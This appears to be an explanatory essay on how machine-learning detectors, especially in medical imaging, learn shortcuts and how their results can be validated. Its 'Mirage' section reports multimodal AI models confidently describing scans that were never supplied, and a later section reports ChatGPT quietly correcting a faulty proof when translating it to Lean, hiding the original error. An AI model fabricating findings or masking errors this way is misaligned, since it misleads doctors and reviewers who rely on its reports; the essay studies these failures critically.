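To show how easily this happens, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients abstained, since a model that always gave the more common answer might also do fairly well. But the researchers say chance doesn't explain the results.

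*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier paper by the same group (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), offers a probable explanation. It found that a network could identify with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and that the centres' patients differed in their demographics and outcomes. If people in one city drink more beer, recognising that city's equipment helps a network predict who drinks beer. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

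Hill's team writes that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". That is surely right, but the networks may have relied on more than equipment. Knees differ somewhat between men and women and between young and old people, and so do drinking habits. A network that detected a patient's sex from the knee would be using a real fact about the patient to predict drinking habits, which the knee does not show.

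In a more serious example, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do by eye. The networks also succeeded on images from other hospitals. The team tested several possible explanations, including body mass index and breast density, but none came close to accounting for the result.

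In 2024, William Lotter studied two widely used X-ray collections and found part of an explanation. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* showed that the technical settings used to take and process the images influenced the networks' predictions. This could happen if, for instance, patients of one race more often had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. A network could then identify race partly from how hospitals treat patients, and it could be accurate in many hospitals if they all treat patients in similar ways. Lotter's finding does not rule out a contribution from anatomy.

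### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

External validation can reveal a shortcut that depends on one hospital's equipment, but some shortcuts work almost everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a tube, and a network may learn to find the tube. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, cites this as a documented case. Zech and colleagues point out that such a detector could perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use. It would tend to miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

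*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained on 12,000 retinal photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar to predict measurements including testosterone. R² is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. For testosterone, R² was 0.54, which looks like evidence that hormone levels leave a trace in the eye.

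But men have far more testosterone than women, and a network can predict sex from these photographs with an AUROC of 0.97. The original network had almost certainly been predicting sex. When the team trained and tested on women alone, R² for testosterone fell to 0.03, and on men alone it fell to 0.04. Having fewer photographs didn't cause the drop, because a network trained on a random half of the data still reached an R² of 0.48.

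Its predictions would probably also be accurate in other countries, since the difference between men and women exists there too. But they would be nearly useless to a doctor, who can find out a patient's sex without a photograph of the retina.

Not all the measurements followed this pattern. R² for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was 0.40 overall, 0.44 in women and 0.19 in men, so the network had detected more than the patient's sex. Part of what it detected was probably age. R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 within four age groups, though R² tends to be lower in narrower groups anyway because there is less variation to predict.

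### Answering questions about images that are not there

Some AI models do well on questions about images without receiving any images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March, studied general-purpose models that accept both text and images, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It covered 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

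The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them to the models without any images. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, with GPT-5 judging which answers counted as doing so. Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke on the left side of a brain in a scan that did not exist. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models made this mistake 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers noticed that the companies' ordinary chat interfaces made it less often than the versions they tested.

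The answers were also right surprisingly often. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks (sets of test questions), four of the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. This figure includes lucky guesses. One benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of its questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 20%, because each question has five options. The model beat guessing by 41.5 percentage points with the images and by 23.8 without them, so it still kept more than half (57%) of its advantage over guessing.

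The researchers then took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the much larger models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had presumably learned regularities in how the benchmark's creators worded the questions and the wrong answers. The held-out questions shared those regularities, just as the held-out scans in the two-hospital example come from the same scanners as the training scans, so the model could score well without being able to read an X-ray.

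GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that the model has two ways of working and uses hidden cues only when it behaves as though it had an image. This is possible, but the instruction also told the model to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, which could have changed its answers for other reasons. The researchers call their explanation an inference that needs testing.

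The models' accuracy did go up with the images, so these results don't show that the models ignore images they are given. The results also don't apply directly to a detector like REDMOD, which receives a scan and no question. They matter most for a doctor who asks a general-purpose model about a scan. If the upload fails, she may get a fluent report anyway. Even if it works, the model may have based its answer on the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that nobody can tell from the answer alone whether this has happened. It compares the model's answers with and without the image and tests whether the difference shows up in the model's internal representations.

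### Predictive patterns that mean nothing to people

A pneumonia detector that relies on the hospital's metal tokens is plainly using the wrong pattern. It is harder to judge a pattern that seems to belong to the thing being detected but makes no sense to people.

Much of the debate about this concerns adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too little for anyone to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought networks made such mistakes because they had fitted random noise in their training data.

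*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks are often responding to something real. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an imperceptible change to each image can lower that average by 0.5. The feature is useful but not robustly useful, because an adversary can bring the average down to −0.2.

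To show that networks learn such features, the team altered photographs imperceptibly until a standard network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the network's mistaken answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| How the team chose the new labels | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10, ten classes) |
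|---|---|
| No change (normal training) | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| The same wrong label for every picture in a class | 43.7% |

If every dog in the training pictures had the label "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats. But the new network in the last row got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, compared with about 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from changes that people could not see.

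This is strong evidence that the networks were not just fitting noise, but it does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and his co-authors acknowledge that other researchers have constructed some that do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular network.

A feature can predict the labels in a data set without belonging to the thing in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10's own test set. If CIFAR-10's cat and dog photographs happened to come from sources that compressed images differently, traces of the compression would pass this test too. Like any held-out test, the experiment shows that the features predict the labels of new images from the same source.

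Whether relying on such a feature is a mistake depends on what makes an answer correct. Ilyas and his co-authors say that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. This fairly describes how training works, but an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the label "cat" is false, however well the feature predicts cats elsewhere.

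With early cancer, the correct answer depends on what happens to the patient, not on how the scan looks to people. A pattern can be non-robust and still be a good sign of disease. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that disease makes every pixel of the pancreas one unit brighter. Lowering every pixel by one unit would erase the sign without a visible difference, but the disease would still have caused the original change.

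### Signal, noise and artefact

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that these features are more than noise but argues that they could be artefacts rather than signal. Artefacts come from the way a processing method interacts with its input, and they can be very informative. The flare in a photograph reveals where a bright light was, though the scene contained no streak or ring of light. When engineers approximate a signal that suddenly jumps by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there.

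Buckner gives the example of his own migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. While he lived in Germany, he got one only when cycling through a certain forest on sunny days, probably because light flickered between the trees. The aura therefore perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

He thinks it would be equally wrong to dismiss a pattern as an artefact just because people cannot make sense of it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to humans. Those contrasts affect which mates the birds choose, so a biologist who ignored them because she couldn't see them would misunderstand the birds' behaviour. Some patterns that networks find may be like these contrasts, and others may be like the aura.

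Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on people's purposes. Lens flares usually spoil a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film. People's purposes do seem to determine whether a flare is unwanted, but they don't determine where it comes from. A doctor might willingly use an artefact of the scanner if it reliably predicted cancer. She would still need to know that it came from the scanner, because a different scanner might not produce it.

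The riddle in Buckner's title is from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", so the evidence alone doesn't determine which description will hold for later emeralds. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people can give some weight to their preference for "green", because evolution shaped their sense of which things are alike. Buckner asks whether networks might have found other descriptions that work as well or better in areas where evolution gave people no useful instincts, such as protein folding.

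A network can learn the wrong pattern when two patterns match on most of its training scans. In the two-hospital example, "has the disease" and "comes from Hospital A" give the same answer for 1,750 of the 2,000 scans, and nothing in the training procedure favours the one that will still work at the next hospital.

Buckner proposes that researchers catalogue the artefacts that networks produce and work out their causes, check whether very different methods find the same pattern, and test whether changing the pattern in the world changes the outcome. Agreement between methods helps guard against an artefact of one network's design, but offers little protection against a shortcut in the data, because networks of any design could learn to recognise Hospital A.

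### Why shortcuts are harder to notice when people cannot see the pattern

A radiologist can look where an aneurysm detector points and see whether there is an aneurysm. If the detector pointed to a metal token instead, she would know that something was wrong. A doctor can't check a pattern this way if she can't see it, so a detector that responds to disease may look the same to her as one that responds to the scanner.

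People can miss even glaring differences between images. Zech and colleagues' network learned to separate X-rays from two departments at Mount Sinai perfectly. Only afterwards, when they went through the images by hand, the researchers realised that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours, so air appeared white, and carried distinctive text. This check would not have helped if the X-ray machines had differed only in a faint texture.

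Without a visible pattern, people have to judge a result largely by whether it seems plausible. Everyone could tell something was wrong with the beer detector because knees have nothing to do with beer. If the same group had trained a network to predict which patients would develop severe knee pain, and it had learned to recognise the clinical centre instead, the result would have looked like a discovery. The network might even have come with persuasive heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the heat maps for the refried-bean predictions spurious.

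REDMOD's result is plausible, and its developers have a reasonable hypothesis about why the textures are associated with cancer. But scanners and their settings also affect texture. If the patients who later developed cancer had been scanned on certain machines more often than the controls, a detector could have learned to recognise the machines and still scored well on the held-out scans. REDMOD's tests at other hospitals could not rule this out, because nobody in those groups had cancer. A detector that recognised only the original machines might flag no one there and score a specificity of 100%. None of this is evidence that REDMOD relies on a shortcut, but a radiologist could not tell from the flagged scans whether it does.

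## Checking a detector without seeing what it sees

Someone who cannot see what a detector responds to can still test whether its results are right. Most of these tests are older than machine learning, because scientists have often had to rely on instruments they could not fully explain. Each test rules out only some kinds of mistake.

### Waiting for the outcome

If REDMOD flags a scan and the patient later develops pancreatic cancer, we know the flag was correct without needing a theory or an expert's opinion of the scan. But for a typical flag, this confirmation took more than a year.

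Doctors who act on the flags can also distort the result. Suppose 100 people in a study have cancer and a detector flags 73 of them. Doctors examine only the people with flags and find all 73 cancers. Only nine of the other 27 people with cancer fall ill before the study ends. The researchers would count 82 cancers and report a sensitivity of 89%, when the true figure is 73%. In intensive care, a prediction can even cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, those patients will usually die, and the model will look accurate.

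### What a positive result means

The share of flags that are correct, or positive predictive value, follows from the detector's error rates and the prevalence, which is the share of people scanned who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For REDMOD at a prevalence of 1%, the share of flags that are correct is 0.0073 / (0.0073 + 0.1871), or about one in 27. The table shows how this share changes with prevalence when 10,000 people are scanned and REDMOD's error rates stay the same.

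| People with cancer among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,278 (the rate in REDMOD's test set) | 933 | 1,648 | 36% |
| 300 | 219 | 1,833 | 11% |
| 100 | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 7 | 1,888 | 0.4% |

As the disease gets rarer, the number of correct flags falls, but the number of false ones stays close to 1,900. For half of REDMOD's flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, it could wrongly flag no more than 73 of 9,900 healthy people, which would require a specificity of about 99.3%.

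Better detectors have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* describes a 2026 analysis that pooled 15 studies of detectors based on texture and similar measurements and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 93%. At a prevalence of 1%, about one flag in nine would be correct. For models that estimate risk from health records, fewer than 1% of flags in the general population are correct. The review recommends that developers report performance at the prevalence where they intend the detector to be used. Doctors can also raise the prevalence among the people they scan by scanning only those already at higher risk. If 300 of every 10,000 people scanned had cancer instead of 100, the same detector's share of correct flags would rise from about one in nine to more than one in four.

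### Testing the detector somewhere else

The results behind the pooled figures also varied a great deal between studies. I², a statistic that estimates how much of this variation is not due to chance, was 88 to 95%. A hospital therefore can't assume it would get the average result. It has to test the detector on its own patients, or at least on patients and scanners much like its own.

External validation can show that a detector fails in a new setting without showing why. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives an example from cosmology. Researchers trained a network on galaxies from simulated universes, and it could estimate from a single galaxy how much matter its universe contained, to within about 10%. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. The simulations may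 differ in some important way, or each network may have learned quirks of the simulations it was trained on. Researchers couldn't easily tell which, because they didn't know what the networks had learned.

A success can be just as hard to interpret, since a detector that finds chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs might pass almost everywhere.

### Planted signals and negative controls

Researchers can sometimes test a detector with a fake signal instead of waiting for a real one. LIGO is an American observatory that looks for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from violent events such as colliding black holes. In September 2010, a small team there secretly moved the mirrors in its instruments to imitate a wave. Their colleagues found the signal, analysed it for about six months and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding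 images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

Researchers could test a nodule detector by adding artificial nodules to clean scans, because they know what nodules look like. They can't test REDMOD this way because they don't know what to add. They could alter the texture in a scan of a healthy pancreas until the score went up, but this would show only that REDMOD responds to the measurements its developers gave it, not that early cancer produces that texture.

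Negative controls use data in which the pattern should be absent. In 2009, Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A common analysis indicated activity in the salmon's brain because it ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the false positives to expect from so many. In 2020, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the middle of chest X-rays, removing most of the lungs, and trained networks to recognise COVID-19 from what was left. The networks did about as well as ones trained on whole images, so good scores on those data were not evidence that a network had found signs of disease in the lungs.

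A similar test for REDMOD would take the same 968 measurements from the spleen instead of the pancreas. If they predicted pancreatic cancer equally well, the signal might come from the scanner, or from weight loss and other changes that the cancer can cause throughout the body before it is diagnosed. If the spleen measurements did not predict cancer, the team could rule out artefacts that affect the whole image, but not a harmless feature of the pancreas that happened to be more common among the cancer patients.

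### When the labels are guesses

Most of these tests assume that the tester knows the right answers, but often the only answers available are experts' opinions. Suppose experts mislabel 10% of the images in a test set. A detector that was always right would score 90%, while one that matched the experts' labels, mistakes included, would score 100%. The worse detector would rank first, and a larger test set with the same kind of labels would not correct this.

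Even labels that are easy to check can contain many errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. People could correct those labels by looking at the photographs again. The specialists who settled disagreements in the aneurysm study could also look at the images again, but this can't settle a disagreement about a pattern that people can't see.

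A better remedy is to get answers from a source other than the image. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the Hubble space telescope's archive. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers trained a network on their answers. The network flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists inspected them and confirmed 1,701. Of these, 670 matched known asteroids. A match is stronger evidence than another opinion about the image, because astronomers had worked out those asteroids' orbits from other observations.

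### Agreement with an independent instrument

A second detector adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first, but it can help if its mistakes are different. Suppose two detectors each have REDMOD's error rates, and doctors act only when both flag a patient. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, both will flag only 3.6% of healthy people (0.189 × 0.189). In the group of 10,000 with 100 cancers, both would flag about 53 people with cancer and 354 without it, so 13% of the patients they both flag would have cancer, compared with 4% for one detector alone. But doctors would miss almost half the cancers.

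Two networks trained on the same scans could easily rely on the same shortcut. A blood test couldn't be misled by a scanner artefact, so its agreement with a CT detector would be stronger evidence that the detector is right. But long-standing inflammation of the pancreas might affect both the blood and the scan, so both tests could be wrong about the same patients.

### Prospective trials

A detector can pass all of these tests and still fail to help patients. Suppose someone would have learned of her cancer at 70 and died at 71. If a detector finds it 475 days earlier and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 71, but her survival after diagnosis rises from 1 year to 2.3. Researchers who compared survival times would see an improvement even though she lived no longer. This is called lead-time bias, and it is a real danger in screening. A British trial of ovarian cancer screening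 in about 200,000 women found more cancers at an early stage but did not significantly reduce deaths.

In a prospective trial, researchers decide in advance what they will measure and then follow patients as doctors use the detector. The best trials assign patients at random. In the Swedish trial MASAI, Kristina Lång and her colleagues assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with help from AI or in the usual way by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group developed cancer, compared with 1.76 in the other group, so radiologists with AI had found more cancers without missing more.

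Radiologists can usually see what a mammogram detector points to, so MASAI is only a rough guide to how REDMOD might perform. AI-PACED, a prospective study of REDMOD, should be a better guide. A trial tests the detector, doctors and follow-up together, and it can succeed without anyone learning which pattern the detector uses.

### The experimenters' regress

Waiting, labelling and comparing instruments all require some way to learn the truth without the detector, and sometimes there isn't one. In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were picking up gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that such experiments couldn't settle the dispute by themselves. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there. But to know whether a detector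 was good, they had to know whether it gave the right result, which depended on whether the waves were there. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

Physicists tried to break the circle by sending pulses of electrical energy into the bars to test how well each setup detected them. Weber's did worse than his critics', but he replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins thought this showed a general weakness of calibration, which assumes that the planted signal is similar enough to the unknown one. In his view, the dispute ended because physicists came to agree on whose experiments to believe, not because logic or data forced them to.

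The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the physicists had good reasons for their choice. For example, Weber had reported that his detector and one in Rochester picked up signals at the same moments. He had misunderstood which time zone the other group's clock used, so the recordings he matched were about four hours apart, and no wave could have caused the matches. His mistake was an accidental negative control, and it counted against his method of analysis whether or not gravitational waves existed. Franklin seems right that physicists can have good evidence against a detector before they know what it should find, though such evidence is better at discrediting a detector than at showing that one works.

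Doctors who use REDMOD to predict cancer avoid the regress because tumours eventually become visible by other means. This would be harder if they used REDMOD to show that a pancreas already contained the tissue disturbances that REDMOD's developers suspect.

### How people validated the first thermometers

The makers of the first thermometers had no standard to check them against. To find out whether mercury rises evenly with temperature, they would have needed another way to measure temperature. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people overcame this problem.

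Early thermometer makers first judged their instruments by their own sense of hot and cold, accepting those whose liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the instruments over that sense. This was reasonable, because the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. They also looked for events that always happened at the same reading, such as water boiling, to use as fixed points on a scale. Readings in boiling water varied more than they had hoped, and they got steadier results by putting the thermometer in the steam.

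Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air still disagreed between the fixed points. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared them without relying on a standard or a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer really measures temperature, all thermometers of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

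Regnault's test is easy to apply to detectors. Researchers can train several copies on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and compare their scores for the same patient. Alexander D'Amour and his colleagues reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that copies with nearly equal held-out scores can behave quite differently on new kinds of data. If the copies disagree about a patient, at least one is wrong, but copies that agree could all be using the same shortcut. Regnault's air thermometers could likewise have agreed with one another and all been wrong. His choice of them gained support later, when physicists developed a theory of temperature that fitted it well.

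### Imaging a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio telescopes around the world. Together they sample so little of the incoming signal that a huge number of images would fit the data. Software has to add assumptions to produce one image, for example that the image is fairly smooth.

The telescope's team had no independent picture for comparison, so it used several imaging methods, each with many settings, and trusted only the features that persisted across them. Doboszewski and Elder explain that a ring persisted for both of the black holes imaged so far, M87* in the galaxy M87 and Sagittarius A* at the centre of our own. For Sagittarius A*, the images fell into four groups, three with a ring and one without. The bright spots on the ring moved depending on the method, so the team treated them as artefacts. The team had also tuned some methods on simulated rings,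 discs and pairs of blobs. The discs and blobs serve as negative controls, since a method that turned a disc into a ring would be no use. All the methods start from the same radio signals, though, so their agreement does little to rule out errors in those signals.

Physicists are less certain about the black hole's surroundings, which they infer using simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. The team tested its simulations of Sagittarius A* against 11 facts drawn from observations, and none of the standard ones passed every test. Two passed nine tests in every version of the software, failing only on how the source varies over time. Six less conventional simulations passed all 11 at first, but each failed at least one after a longer run. The simulations may lack some physics, or one of the measurements may be wrong. Physicists can't easily tell which, because they use the observations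 to test the simulations and the simulations to interpret the observations. This problem is much like the experimenters' regress, and it arose without any machine learning.

Doboszewski and Elder think that scientists can trust an opaque method if it meets certain conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
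- Researchers have tested the method in an area they already know by other means, and use it only there. In a new area, its results have to agree with those of independent methods.

PRIMO, a machine learning method trained on 30,720 simulated snapshots, is an example of what the last condition rules out. It learned from the simulations how fine detail goes with coarse detail, and used this to produce an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. A version trained on random structures instead of black hole simulations could still reconstruct black hole images, though less efficiently. But the sharpest details are too fine for the telescope to resolve, and no independent method can check them, so Doboszewski and Elder say they should not be treated as reliable. PRIMO also relies on a mass for the black hole that comes partly from an earlier analysis of the same observations, so agreement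 with that analysis is not independent confirmation. Chang accepts building on earlier results as long as later work can correct them. PRIMO can do little to correct the simulations, because they determine which details it can add.

Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to insist that anyone be able to interpret a method that meets these conditions. This is convincing for repeated observations of the same black hole at the same resolution, but less so for a hospital, where the patients and scanners may change without anyone noticing that the detector is now processing unfamiliar data.

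### Reconstructing destroyed artefacts

Khosrowi and Finn's *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* discusses IberianVoxel, a system that completes fragments of ancient Iberian pottery as three-dimensional models. One of its two networks generates pots, and the other learns to tell them from scans of real ones, which pushes the first to generate more convincing pots. Archaeologists who assessed the results at the developers' request judged the style to be correct and rated the reconstructions between "Good and Very Good". But they had no access to the missing pieces either, and a pot can look right to an expert without matching any pot that existed.

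Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more advanced system, AlphaPot, and a better way to test it. Researchers scan intact pots, break them or simulate the damage, and check whether AlphaPot can recover the original shapes. Because those shapes are known, success would be strong evidence that AlphaPot works on similar pots. But the pots that survive intact may be unusual. If most of them came from graves and most fragments came from houses, AlphaPot could do well on the test but still reconstruct the real fragments badly.

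Suppose AlphaPot completes a fragment with a rim typical of a distant town. An archaeologist might wonder whether the rim is evidence of trade or only a hypothesis that needs evidence. Khosrowi and Finn argue that a reconstruction from a well-tested system is at least higher-order evidence, the philosopher Wendy Parker's term for evidence that other evidence exists. The archaeologist can learn from it what thousands of scanned pots indicate about this one, even if she has never studied them. Khosrowi and Finn also tentatively suggest that such a system can produce new "synthetic" evidence, because it can find patterns in the scans that no expert could find.

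The archaeologist can learn something new this way, as the second suggestion says, but she could overestimate how much evidence she has. The reconstruction comes from the fragment and the scanned pots, so if she counted it as further evidence, she would be counting the same pots twice. A more useful precaution would be to have AlphaPot generate many completions of the same fragment. If the rim differed between completions, she should disregard it, as the telescope team disregarded the bright spots.

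### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians can check a result by reading its proof, a method that doctors, astronomers and archaeologists lack. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, too many for a person to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read and check all of it. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who accept results only because a genius named Simon says they are true. Tymoczko didn't reject the theorem, but he thought that believing it depended partly on empirical evidence that computers are reliable.

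A mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checking program is fairly small, and a proof that passes is valid whoever wrote it. Georges Gonthier used a similar system, Coq, to check a proof of the four colour theorem in 2005.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 showed the value of such checks. The unreleased model that wrote them had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated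 an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

People are struggling to check the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the company publishes it, other mathematicians are in the same position as Simon's colleagues on Mars.

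A Lean check shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a translation into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have thought the original proof was sound.

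Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even with a perfect check, someone has to read the formal statement of the theorem and check that it matches what mathematicians mean, though the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

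In a proof that Lean checks, each step guarantees that a line is true if the earlier lines are. A trained detector such as REDMOD has no steps of this kind. Its calculations produce a score, which is connected to cancer only by a statistical association among past patients. A program could confirm that REDMOD did all its arithmetic correctly, but the arithmetic would be just as correct when REDMOD flagged a healthy patient. Nobody can even state the theorem to prove, because nobody can define "will develop pancreatic cancer" in terms of pixel values. Engineers can prove narrower claims about some networks, such as that changing every pixel of a particular scan by less than a certain amount would not change the verdict, but that verdict could still be wrong.

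## Checking a detector by finding out what it responds to

A detector can pass every indirect check while responding to a pattern that nobody has identified, so researchers also try to find the pattern. If they succeed, they can distinguish a sign of disease from a trace of the scanner, and they may also learn something about the disease. One of the longest-running attempts concerns networks that can identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The result has no medical use, but several research groups have spent years trying to find out how the networks do it.

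### Telling men's retinas from women's

*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018) reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an AUROC of 0.97. This was a side result. Ryan Poplin and his colleagues at Google had trained the network on about 1.8 million photographs, mainly to predict risk factors for heart disease. Ophthalmologists had been looking into eyes since the mid-1800s without suspecting that a photograph of the retina could reveal sex.

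*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists several features that a network might use to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They include the layout of the blood vessels, the distance between the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the small pit that gives the sharpest vision), and stray mascara. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which classified 82.9% of photographs correctly, and used it to test another idea. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, so a woman's retina might have a faint mosaic pattern that a man's lacks. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they can't have this mosaic. If the network relied on it, it should have classified their retinas as male. It classified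 33 of 36 as female, so Dieck and colleagues dropped the idea.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, showed that clinicians could build such a network without writing any code. On held-out photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, it had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell to 78.6%.

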